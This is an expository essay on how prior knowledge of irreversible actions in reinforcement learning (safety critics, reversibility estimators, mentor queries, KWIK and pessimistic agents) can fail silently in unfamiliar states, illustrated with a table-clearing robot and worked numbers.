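# When prior knowledge of irreversible actions fails silently in unfamiliar states

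## Prior knowledge about irreversible actions and how it fails without warning

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and a new state follows, usually with some randomness. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. Researchers normally train agents by trial and error, often over millions of steps, but some actions don't allow a second trial. A robot that breaks a glass cannot practise on that glass again. Before the first trial, engineers therefore give agents some knowledge of which actions to avoid. This knowledge covers only some states. In other states, an agent can still get a confident answer about which actions are safe, act on it, and cause irreversible damage without warning.

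### What makes an action irreversible

The standard definition of an irreversible action is based on reachability, meaning the set of states the agent can still get to. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. They describe this informally as an environment where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". After an irreversible action, the agent can no longer return to the states it could reach before, or can do so only by sacrificing too much.

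Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turn this into a number. The degree of reversibility of an action $a$ in a state $s$ is the best probability of coming back to $s$ that any policy can achieve:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \sup_{\pi} P_\pi(\text{the agent visits } s \text{ again} \mid \text{it took } a \text{ in } s).$$

A value of 1 means reversible and 0 means irreversible, with values in between when chance plays a part. Checking for a return to $s$ itself is enough, because an agent back in $s$ can again reach everything it could reach from there. A second version, $\varphi_K$, counts only returns within $K$ steps. In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a box against a wall that takes at least 17 moves to put back after a push, so the push counts as reversible when $K = 20$ but not when $K = 10$.

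In practice, actions have three degrees of reversibility. The agent can undo some actions itself, such as sliding a glass to the left. Others need someone else to undo them, which takes effort or money. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robot arms that push an object off a table and cannot get it back, though a person can pick it up. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that tips over a milk carton in a fridge, after which someone has to wipe up and fetch a new carton. Actions of the third degree, such as breaking a glass, cannot be undone by anyone. The boundary between the second and third degrees depends on who is around to help and how much effort or money the help takes, so a person has to set it.

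The actions to worry about are those that do harm and cannot be undone. Irreversible actions are not always harmful. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels need at least one irreversible push. Avoiding harm also doesn't guarantee a way back. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a rover explores terrain beside a crater. A version that checked only for safety soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target, while a version that checked only whether it could return treated every place on the map as reachable.

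An agent cannot safely find out which actions are irreversible by trying them. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) states that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states". Most exploration methods with good guarantees assume ergodicity, and Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before such a method had explored much. They conclude that an agent must be able to learn about an action before trying it. The knowledge therefore has to come from another source and extend to states the agent has never seen, where it can be wrong.

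Four things commonly carry it:

- A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the probability that an action leads to a later safety violation.
- Demonstrations, which are recordings of a competent person or controller at work, carry the knowledge mostly by omission, since the dangerous action is the one nobody performs.
- A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, so that the agent can foresee a fall without causing one, although, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns, an optimistic model predicts benign outcomes for unsafe actions and so delays intervention.
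- A pretrained language model has absorbed a great deal of text about what breaks, spills and burns.

### The safety critic

The critic is the carrier with the plainest mathematics. Let $c(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a violation (a dropped object, a fall) and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues define the critic for a policy $\pi$ as the discounted probability of a violation, now or later:

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, c(s_{t+k})\Big],$$

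where the episode ends at the first violation and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later violations count for less. The same quantity satisfies a recursive equation, called a Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

The equation sets the risk to 1 if the current state is a violation. Otherwise, the risk is the discounted average risk of the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$. The factor $1-c(s)$ stops the count at the first violation, so the value never exceeds 1. A neural network learns from many recorded steps by reducing the squared gap between the two sides of the equation. High risk estimates therefore spread backwards from a fall to the step before it, and then to earlier steps.

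With $\gamma=1$, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note, the value is exactly the probability of a future violation. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains why a discount is useful for a related safety value, one that tracks the worst safety margin along a path. Discounting ensures that repeated application of the equation brings the estimates towards one answer, which need not happen otherwise. The discount then acts like a probability that the episode continues. But it also shrinks the value given to distant harm. With $\gamma=0.9$, an action certain to lead to a violation in thirty steps has a value of about 0.04. If the agent accepts any action valued under 0.05, it will accept this one even with a perfectly trained critic.

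The value also depends on what the policy does next. A careful push is riskier if a clumsy movement follows it. Srinivasan and colleagues found that data from an early, random policy could make even cautious actions look unsafe, so they trained the critic on data collected while it was already constraining the policy.

The critic learned to estimate risk in an environment where failures do not matter. On a new task, it then blocked every action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold. In one simulation, a four-legged robot was pre-trained to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and a robot without a critic fell about three times as often. The method can therefore work well when the new task resembles the old one.

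The accompanying safety theorem depends on that resemblance because it assumes that the pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up later. A state is *covered* if it is close enough to the training data for what the critic learned there to hold. Srinivasan and colleagues list queries from outside the data as a topic for future study.

The network has no built-in check for whether its training data covered a given state. It is a fixed chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and the last step of a critic typically squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It therefore produces a number for any image of the right size. Unlike a lookup table, which would have an empty cell for a state that never occurred in training, it has no output that means "no data".

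A neural network's output on unfamiliar inputs is partly predictable. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and then gave them increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs tended to drift towards a constant close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the constant terms in the network took over. For a network trained on squared error, the best single guess is the average of the training targets. Kang and colleagues did not test safety critics, but where violations are rare in the training data, the average target is low, so a critic would probably drift towards rating unfamiliar actions as safe. They also report exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and suggest choosing the training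 objective so that the constant is a cautious one.

Suppose a robot arm clears tables. Engineers trained its critic on thousands of pushes on tables with a raised rim, counting a glass that fell and broke as a violation. The rim stopped any glass that the arm pushed to the edge, so the critic correctly learned that pushes towards the edge carry little risk. The robot now works at a table without a rim, and its policy proposes the same push. The critic estimates the risk at 0.02, when it is actually close to 1.

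Every training image included the rim. A critic that uses the rim and one that ignores it would have fitted those images equally well, so nothing in training favoured the first. A rimless table differs from the familiar ones only by a thin line around the border, so the network may process it like any other table, without its output drifting towards the average.

### A definition of silent failure

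Suppose the robot has, besides its critic, an *alarm score* $u$: some number that ought to rise when the critic's estimate deserves no trust. It might measure how unusual the camera image is, or how far several separately trained critics disagree. Let $\epsilon$ be the risk threshold, $\tau$ the alarm threshold, $\hat Q$ the critic's estimate and $Q$ the true risk. Let $t^*$ be the last moment at which stopping would still prevent the harm. A *silent failure* is a case in which all of the following hold:

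1. $\hat Q(s,a) < \epsilon$, so the action counts as safe.
2. $Q(s,a) \geq \epsilon$, so the action is unsafe, and the agent cannot undo the harm.
3. $u < \tau$ at every moment up to and including $t^*$.

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) built a robot controller whose critic outputs a risk estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate. If either value reaches its threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over. Otherwise, the robot carries out the action. A silent failure occurs when an action is unsafe but both values are below their thresholds, so the robot carries it out.

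The term "silent failure" comes from work on classifiers. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) consider a classifier whose answer is accepted only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. A silent failure is a wrong answer that is accepted. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) applies the same idea to language models with a threshold of 0.65, and calls a correct answer below the threshold a "lucky guess". The definition needs two changes for irreversible actions. The only error that counts is mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one, and the warning has to come before the action is taken.

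Four cases test the definition. The numbers are invented, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$.

| Case | Estimated risk | True risk | Alarm score | Silent failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless table with a glass top | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.8 before the push | No |
| Rimmed table under a bright green cloth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.8 before the push | No |
| Rimmed table from the training set, tall glass | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.1 throughout | Yes |
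| Rimless wooden table | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.1, then 0.9 as the glass tips | Yes |

At the glass-topped table the critic is badly wrong and nothing breaks. The prior knowledge failed, the alarm worked, and the robot stopped.

The green cloth causes a *false alarm*, meaning that the detector flags a harmless case. The state is new, but the critic's output happens to be correct, so the result is an unnecessary pause.

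The tall glass is the awkward case because it is familiar. The training data contained plenty of tall glasses that toppled over the rim, but the network averaged them with short ones and estimated too low a risk. A critic carries over what it learned in covered states, including its mistakes. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar states would not flag the glass, even when working as designed. Real critics also miss danger in familiar conditions. Shithil and Liu tested a critic of the Srinivasan type on a simulated task where a robot carries a nut to a peg. Under the same conditions as in training, it flagged only 23% of the unsafe runs. Their own critic flagged 27% on estimated risk alone and 66% once they added its uncertainty output, which still left about a third unflagged.

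If one glass in a hundred has a hairline crack that no camera can see, and the critic estimates a 0.01 chance of breakage, then a cracked glass that breaks is the result of bad luck, not a wrong estimate.

At the wooden table, an alarm is useful only if it goes off in time. If the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second and the controller makes ten decisions a second, the glass travels 3 centimetres between decisions. A glass with a base 7 centimetres wide tips once its centre passes the edge, which is 3.5 centimetres after it first sticks out. A detector that needs to see the overhang therefore has roughly one decision to work with. The glass may also slide on after the arm stops, and the point of no return comes before the fall. An alarm after that point is too late to save the glass, but an evaluation that only checks whether the alarm went off at some point in the run would still record a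 success.

### Novel, uncertain, wrong and dangerous

People often use "novel", "uncertain", "wrong" and "dangerous" interchangeably, and detectors fail when their designers confuse the four. A state is *novel*, or out-of-distribution, if it is unlike the training data by some stated measure. *Uncertain* describes a model's output. A prediction is *wrong* if it does not match what happens. An action is *dangerous* because of its consequences, whatever any model predicts. The green cloth is only novel, provided the alarm comes from the image and not from the critic's uncertainty. With the tall glass, the action is dangerous and the critic's estimate is wrong, but the state is not novel and the critic's output is not uncertain. A push that the critic correctly rates at 0.95 is dangerous but causes no harm, because the robot does not carry it out.

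Jaeger and colleagues found that the field of out-of-distribution detection had mixed up two of the four. Researchers said they aimed to catch a classifier's errors, but they scored their detectors on how well they identified images from outside the training distribution. Those images can easily differ from the ones the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that separates apes from bears may recognise an ape of a breed it never saw in training and misclassify one of a familiar breed.

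Uncertainty needs more care, because it comes in two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data would not reduce it: on a wobbly table, a glass sometimes tips and sometimes does not. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data would reduce it. The usual formula measures uncertainty as entropy, $H$, which is zero for a sure outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For an outcome $y$, an input $x$, data $D$ and model parameters $\theta$,

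$$H(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x, D).$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the correct model. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, which is how much we would learn about the outcome by finding out which model is correct.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, as researchers use it, is contradictory. The position paper *Position* (2025) finds three incompatible meanings of epistemic uncertainty: disagreement between plausible models, the number of plausible models left, and how well the training data support a prediction. These meanings can give very different results for the rimless table. Suppose that after a million pushes on rimmed tables, two models remain plausible: tables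 stop glasses, or rims stop glasses. Counting the models gives almost no uncertainty, since only two remain. Measuring their disagreement gives the maximum, since they predict opposite outcomes. The training data support neither prediction.

Whether more data would reduce the uncertainty also depends on the kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case with one bit of uncertainty, as much as in a fair coin toss. This uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet no amount of data from the same distribution reduces it, while a single observation of another kind removes it. The table is a similar case, because another million pushes against rims would not reduce the robot's uncertainty about rimless tables. One push on a rimless table would resolve it but break a glass. If the robot already had reason to suspect that rims matter, touching along the edge would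 resolve the uncertainty without breaking anything.

The uncertainty described so far is that of an ideal reasoner who considers both explanations. A single trained network learns only one of them, and its output doesn't reflect the other. Its measured uncertainty can therefore be low even where the data don't determine which explanation is correct. A false prediction in such a case is a *confidently wrong prediction*.

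### The opposite error

A critic can also rate a reversible action as irreversible, or a safe one as unsafe. The robot then leaves alone glasses that it could have moved. When Srinivasan and colleagues tested a simulated hand turning a cube, their agent dropped the cube least often of the methods compared, but a version with no critic performed the task better. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trades performance for safety by training its critic to overestimate the probability of failure.

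The rarer irreversible actions are, the more harmless actions a detector blocks for each irreversible one it catches. Ferret reports that only about 1% of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, or about 10 in every 1,000. A detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest would block about 99 harmless actions, roughly ten for every irreversible one it caught.

A safety filter can avoid accepting hazards by refusing more actions, and in the extreme case by refusing all of them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) makes this trade-off precise. A correctly calibrated filter keeps the probability of accepting a hazard under a chosen limit however poor its classifier is, but a worse classifier typically refuses more safe actions. If the filter's internal representation does not distinguish a safe action from a hazard, a filter that accepts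 no hazards has to refuse both. For example, a robot whose camera is too coarse to show a table's rim would have to stop pushing glasses towards any edge. The limit is guaranteed only if the hazards used for calibration are statistically interchangeable with the ones the robot meets later, so calibrating on tables with rims gives no guarantee for tables without them.

An overcautious robot may also never discover that a refusal was needless, because it never performs the action and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake. A silent failure, by contrast, becomes apparent when glass breaks.

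### Reversibility from the order of events

The same method can produce both errors. Grinsztajn and colleagues learn reversibility from recordings alone, without anyone labelling what is irreversible. Ferret explains the idea by comparing a falling glass with a falling rubber ball. The glass shatters, so it is always on the table before it is on the floor. The ball bounces back, so each order turns up about half the time. The researchers therefore take pairs of moments from a recording, shuffle them, and train a network to predict which came first. They treat a step as irreversible if the network predicts the order with near-certainty, and as reversible if the predicted probability is near 50%.

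This can work well. In a pole-balancing task, an agent that acted at random, with the estimator blocking its irreversible moves, kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps, while standard trained agents lasted fewer than 3,000. The estimator had learned from random runs that lasted about 20 steps on average.

Its theory, though, depends on the policy that made the recordings. The estimated reversibility is always at least half the probability of return under that policy. The theory covers what other policies could undo only if the recording policy gives every action at least some probability $\rho$. Then an action that some policy is certain to undo within $K$ steps has an estimated reversibility of at least $\rho^K/2$. For the Sokoban box that takes 17 moves to put back, and a recording policy that picks among four moves at random, this minimum is about 3 in 100 billion, which is too low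 to distinguish the box from one that is stuck for good.

Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent always visits one place before another, the network will treat the passage as one-way, even if the agent could go back. To avoid this, they rely on agents whose policies keep changing and stay partly random. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that a nearly deterministic policy can lead the estimator to mislabel reversible steps as irreversible, and the reverse. They instead count how often the agent actually returns to a state within $K$ steps, but that count also depends on where the agent chooses to go.

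The clearing robot could make either mistake. If it had pushed glasses to the rim and pulled them back, both orders would appear in its recordings, so it would count the push as reversible and apply that estimate at the rimless table. If it had only pushed glasses outwards, it would judge the same push against the same rim to be as irreversible as a fall.

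## What must be assumed before an agent can recognise unfamiliar danger

A critic that uses the rim of a table and a critic that ignores it fit the clearing robot's training data equally well. A better alarm does not solve this problem, because for any alarm, one can describe two worlds in which it behaves identically and is wrong in one. Engineers can only build an alarm that works by assuming that some worlds do not occur. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions, and each can fail.

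### Two worlds and one alarm

Let a *world* be a complete account of how the environment responds to every action. The argument has three premises:

1. The alarm depends only on past data and the present observation, and perhaps on some random numbers.
2. Two worlds can produce the same past data and the same present observation, and still differ in whether the agent can undo its next action.
3. The same inputs give the same output, or the same probability of each output if the alarm uses random numbers.

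The alarm therefore goes off with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. The probability of a false alarm in the harmless world is then $p$, and the probability of a miss in the dangerous world is $1-p$. These add up to 1, so no design can bring both below one half.

Suppose the robot at the rimless table could be in either of two worlds. In one, a lip of clear plastic, too thin for the camera to detect, stops the glass at the edge, while in the other there is no lip and the glass falls. The data and the image are identical in both worlds, so the alarm responds the same way.

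The third premise is hard to dispute, since it only describes what a computation is. The agent could try to escape the first by gathering more evidence, either by feeling along the edge or by asking a mentor, a person or system whose answer depends on which world is real. But the decision to feel or ask also depends only on past data and the present observation, so the agent does it in both worlds or in neither. If it asks, a false alarm leads to one question instead of an abandoned task. An agent that asks a competent mentor before every action never misses a danger, but it doesn't save anyone any work. To ask less often, it has to rely on the second premise being false for the worlds it will actually meet.

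### Heaven or Hell

Refusing to act does not always solve the problem either. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. If it avoids an untried action because that action might lead to Hell, it might miss Heaven.

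*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives an early numerical example. In one environment, the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 at every later step. A second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. Over $T$ steps, a policy that suits one environment earns $T$ there and nothing in the other. Choosing the first action by coin toss earns an expected $T/2$ in both, half the maximum.

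Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity or periodic resets. A less obvious way to avoid it is through the choice of score. Theorists measure an agent by its *regret*, the gap between its results and those of a reference policy. If they compare the two only from the agent's current state, an agent in Hell scores perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* defends this kind of score as fairer, on the grounds that the agent made a single wrong decision with too little information. That may be fair to the agent, but it hides the irreversible mistake. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is $T-1$.

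### Are such pairs of worlds rare?

Tables aren't designed to fool robots, so one might expect these pairs of worlds to matter only in theory. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs do perform reasonably well on common benchmarks, and theorists have tried to explain why.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a learner that sees samples from a familiar distribution and must later tell inputs from that distribution apart from inputs from a second, unseen one. Without restrictions, this is impossible because too many pairs of distributions fit the same samples. It remains impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are assumed never to overlap, however many samples the learner draws.

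Garov and Chaudhuri study a cautious rule that accepts an input only if no pair of distributions consistent with the samples would make it unfamiliar. If every non-overlapping pair is possible, the rule accepts only exact repeats of the samples. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, the rule accepts everything within $\tau$ of a sample, which with enough samples is nearly everything familiar. They prove that detection is possible with such a gap, and also for non-overlapping distributions if one of the two has a sufficiently smooth density.

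They think practical detectors plausibly succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like these. Fang (2024) also proves several impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, but notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

The objection has some force, because the impossibility results cover all worlds and the real one may well be less dangerous than the worst of them. But an agent that can do irreversible harm needs more than good average performance. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 pushes a day, one push in 10,000 is ambiguous in the way described above, half of the ambiguous pushes are dangerous, and the alarm stays silent for all of them. The robot then breaks a glass about every 20 days. That rate would be tolerable in a café, but probably not in a hospital that used the same robot to handle medicines.

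The helpful properties are also least certain where the agent most needs them, when only a small visual difference marks the danger. Garov and Chaudhuri expect a gap between inputs that differ in kind or in style, but a rimless table differs from a rimmed one by a thin line. Even where there is a gap, it only helps the agent tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and the agent needs a further assumption to conclude that familiar inputs are safe.

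### Local generalization

Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption *local generalization*. Informally, if a mentor approved an action in one state, it is probably also safe in similar states. Formally, there is a constant $L$ such that for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every step $t$,

$$\big|\,\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \;\leq\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

Here $s$ is the present state and $s'$ is an earlier state in which the agent learned the mentor's choice. Under the mentor's policy $\pi^m$, $\pi^m(s)$ is what the mentor would do now and $\pi^m(s')$ is what the mentor did then. The function $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The left side is therefore the change in this probability when the agent takes the mentor's earlier action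 instead of the one the mentor would take now. On the right, $\lVert s-s'\rVert$ is the straight-line distance between the two states, each written as a list of $n$ numbers, and $L$ is the most the probability may change per unit of distance. With $L=2$, using the mentor's action from a state 0.05 away lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.1.

Both terms on the left concern the same state $s$, so the assumption allows two neighbouring states to differ greatly in danger, as long as the same action is about right in both.

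Suppose that if the robot pushes at the rimless table, the glass breaks with probability 0.95, and that the mentor would safely leave the glass alone. Using the advice "push" from a rimmed table then raises the probability of breaking the glass by 0.95. With $L=2$, the assumption holds only if the two tables are at least 0.475 apart. If they are 0.01 apart, the assumption allows an increase of at most 0.02, so it excludes the world in which the glass falls. The robot then pushes even if that world is the real one. Local generalization defeats the second premise by excluding such worlds.

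### When to follow the policy and when to ask

The algorithm keeps a record of states in which it asked for help and what the mentor did there. It also trains an ordinary policy to imitate the mentor. At each step it does the following:

1. It observes the state $s_t$, and the learned policy proposes an action.
2. It searches the record for the nearest state in which the mentor chose *that same action*.
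3. If this state is more than $\varepsilon$ away, or if there is none, the agent asks. It then does what the mentor does and adds the state and the answer to the record.
4. Otherwise it carries out its own proposal.

At randomly chosen steps the agent also asks in order to train the policy, whether or not the state is familiar.

The second step compares actions as well as states, whereas an ordinary novelty check compares only states. If the nearest entry in the record is a table where the mentor left the glass alone, that entry does not count in favour of pushing the glass, however close the match.

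The safety guarantee comes from multiplying a bound on how often the agent errs by a bound on the loss from each error. Standard learning theory limits how often the policy's proposal differs from the mentor's choice. When the agent acts on a proposal that differs, the mentor has chosen the same action in some state within $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so by local generalization the loss is at most $L\varepsilon$.

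### What the theorems guarantee

Local generalization alone is not enough. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general an agent either keeps asking for help at a substantial share of its steps or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides a line of states into many short sections, each with its own correct action. Wrong actions do the most harm in the middle of a section and none at its borders, so the correct action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

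To see how small risks add up, let $L=1$ and suppose the agent takes a million steps, asks 1,000 questions and faces about 31,600 sections. At least 97% of the sections contain no question, so the agent has to guess in them and is wrong half the time. Each wrong guess lowers the probability of survival by only about 0.000008 on average. After nearly half a million wrong guesses, the agent has about a 2% chance of having avoided catastrophe, even though the mentor's policy is perfectly safe.

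The problem can be solved by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One standard condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every possible combination of answers. The environment must also not concentrate its states too sharply. Under these conditions, the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor goes to zero as the planned number of steps $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor. The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's. These guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor, so a robot whose mentor breaks glasses may break them too.

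A simple policy class does not help without local generalization. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues consider a mentor who takes one action inside one narrow section and another everywhere else, in a world where any action other than the mentor's is fatal. With the same 1,000 questions and 31,600 sections, the agent has about a 3% chance of finding the special section, and about 30 of its million steps fall inside it. As $T$ grows, catastrophe becomes practically certain for any agent that asks questions on a share of steps that goes to zero.

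### The bounds in numbers

The 2025 paper sets the threshold at $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of state dimensions. The number of questions then grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out constants.

| State dimensions | Threshold $\varepsilon$ for a million steps | Questions in a million steps | Steps needed before the agent asks at only 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
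| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 0.87 | 930,000 | $10^{404}$ |

At ten decisions a second, $10^{12}$ steps take about 3,000 years. So many steps are needed because the agent's questions must cover the space of states, and the number of fixed-size neighbourhoods needed to fill a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large $n$ their bounds hardly improve on asking every time.

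The safety bound is also weak at this scale. With two dimensions and a million steps, the formula allows about 10 errors, each adding 0.01, for a total of 0.1. It also includes a factor of the logarithm of $T$, which is about 14 here. With every other factor set to 1, the bound on the total extra risk is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

These are worst-case upper limits for an agent that starts with no knowledge, so they don't predict how a particular robot would do. Plaut and colleagues expect that with an initial data set, the agent would not need to ask questions across the whole space. The robot's thousands of pushes on rimmed tables could serve as such a data set if a mentor had approved them. But they would not cover the rimless table, where recognising the danger would still depend on the distance.

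### The distance has to track danger

Plaut and colleagues suggest that X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, local generalization might fail for an encoding that represents size as just another number. They reply that a more nuanced encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar.

This makes the assumption easy to satisfy in theory, because for almost any danger someone can devise an encoding that puts the dangerous cases far from the safe ones. But that person must already know where the danger begins, which the agent was supposed to find out. Adding features in the hope that one of them matters makes the encoding more likely to reflect a missing rim, but it also leads to more questions. In the table above, going from two numbers to ten raises the share of steps with a question from 10% to 53%.

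Plaut and colleagues' main reply is that the agent doesn't need the encoding or the value of $L$. It needs only the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant state in its record, which they consider more tractable than building a full encoding. This reduces what the agent has to compute, but the assumption is just as strong, because the distances must still come from *some* encoding in which local generalization holds. In their list of limitations, they acknowledge that the algorithm needs these distances to be perfectly accurate. They compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem.

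In practice the distance would often come from a trained network, which can fail in the same states as the critic. A network trained only on rimmed tables may ignore the rim, as the critic does, and compute a small distance to the nearest approved push, so the agent does not ask. The algorithm also assumes that the agent observes the full state, so even a perfect distance would not account for a clear plastic lip or a hairline crack that the agent cannot see.

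### Answering correctly or saying "I don't know"

An agent can also decide what past data cover without using distance. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a form of learning called KWIK, in which the learner starts with a class of possible rules that includes the true one. For each input, it must either give an answer within a set accuracy or reply "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of "I don't know" replies must also be bounded.

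Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent travels along a network of paths. Each stretch has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with hidden weights. The agent has taken the middle route and seen that features $[1,1,1]$ cost 3 and $[1,0,0]$ cost 1. Ordinary regression might produce weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit these data perfectly. With those weights, the agent estimates the top route at 14 and stays on the middle route at 13 forever, although the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner predicts a cost only when the data determine it. Features $[0,1,1]$ are the difference between the two known cases, so they must cost 2. Features $[0,0,1]$ are not a combination of known cases, so the learner outputs "I don't know".

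How close features are to known cases does not affect whether their cost is determined. Features $[10,10,10]$ are far from anything the agent has seen, yet their cost must be 30. The cost of features $[1,0,0.1]$ is undetermined, even though they are only 0.1 away from a known case.

For a finite class of rules without noise, the learner can keep every rule that fits the data and answer only when they all give the same prediction. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one rule. At the rimless table, the rules "tables stop glasses" and "rims stop glasses" would give different predictions, so the robot would hold back, but only if someone had included the rule about rims in the class. If every rule in the class ignores rims, they all give the same wrong prediction. Li and colleagues leave open how to adapt KWIK to a true rule outside the class. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate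 reinforcement learning* (2011) later took up that limitation.

The ban on errors can force a KWIK learner to say "I don't know" very often. When learning which of $n$ yes-or-no conditions must all hold for an outcome, a learner that is allowed mistakes can make as few as $n+1$ or fewer, while a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million "I don't know" replies. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues falls between the two because it allows errors, but only where local generalization keeps the resulting harm small.

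Li and colleagues developed KWIK for agents that explore, which learn about an unknown path by trying it. An agent facing an irreversible action must instead avoid trying it and learn the outcome from another source.

### Assuming the worst, with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a Bayesian agent that considers both worlds possible and prepares for the worse one. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each world in a set, and updates these probabilities as observations come in. At each step it takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among those worlds. If every policy has a worst case of zero, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers, with some randomness, when the mentor might do much better than the agent's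 own pessimistic estimate.

Consider an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a glass going over an edge. For the true world $\mu$ there is a twin $\mu_E$, which is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after. As long as $E$ has not happened, no observation can separate the two, so the probability of the twin stays in a fixed proportion to that of the truth. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, the twin remains among the worlds that the agent considers, and in the twin any action that causes $E$ is worthless. Cohen and Hutter prove that

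$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E) \;\leq\; \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)} ,$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world and $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability divided by that of the true world. The denominator is therefore just the prior probability of the twin. If that is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even think of it in advance, although some world in the set must be able to detect it.

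The protection applies to harmless novelties as well as harmful ones, so the mentor must also be the first to take useful new actions. The probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero over time, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long that takes. Their agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of possible worlds.

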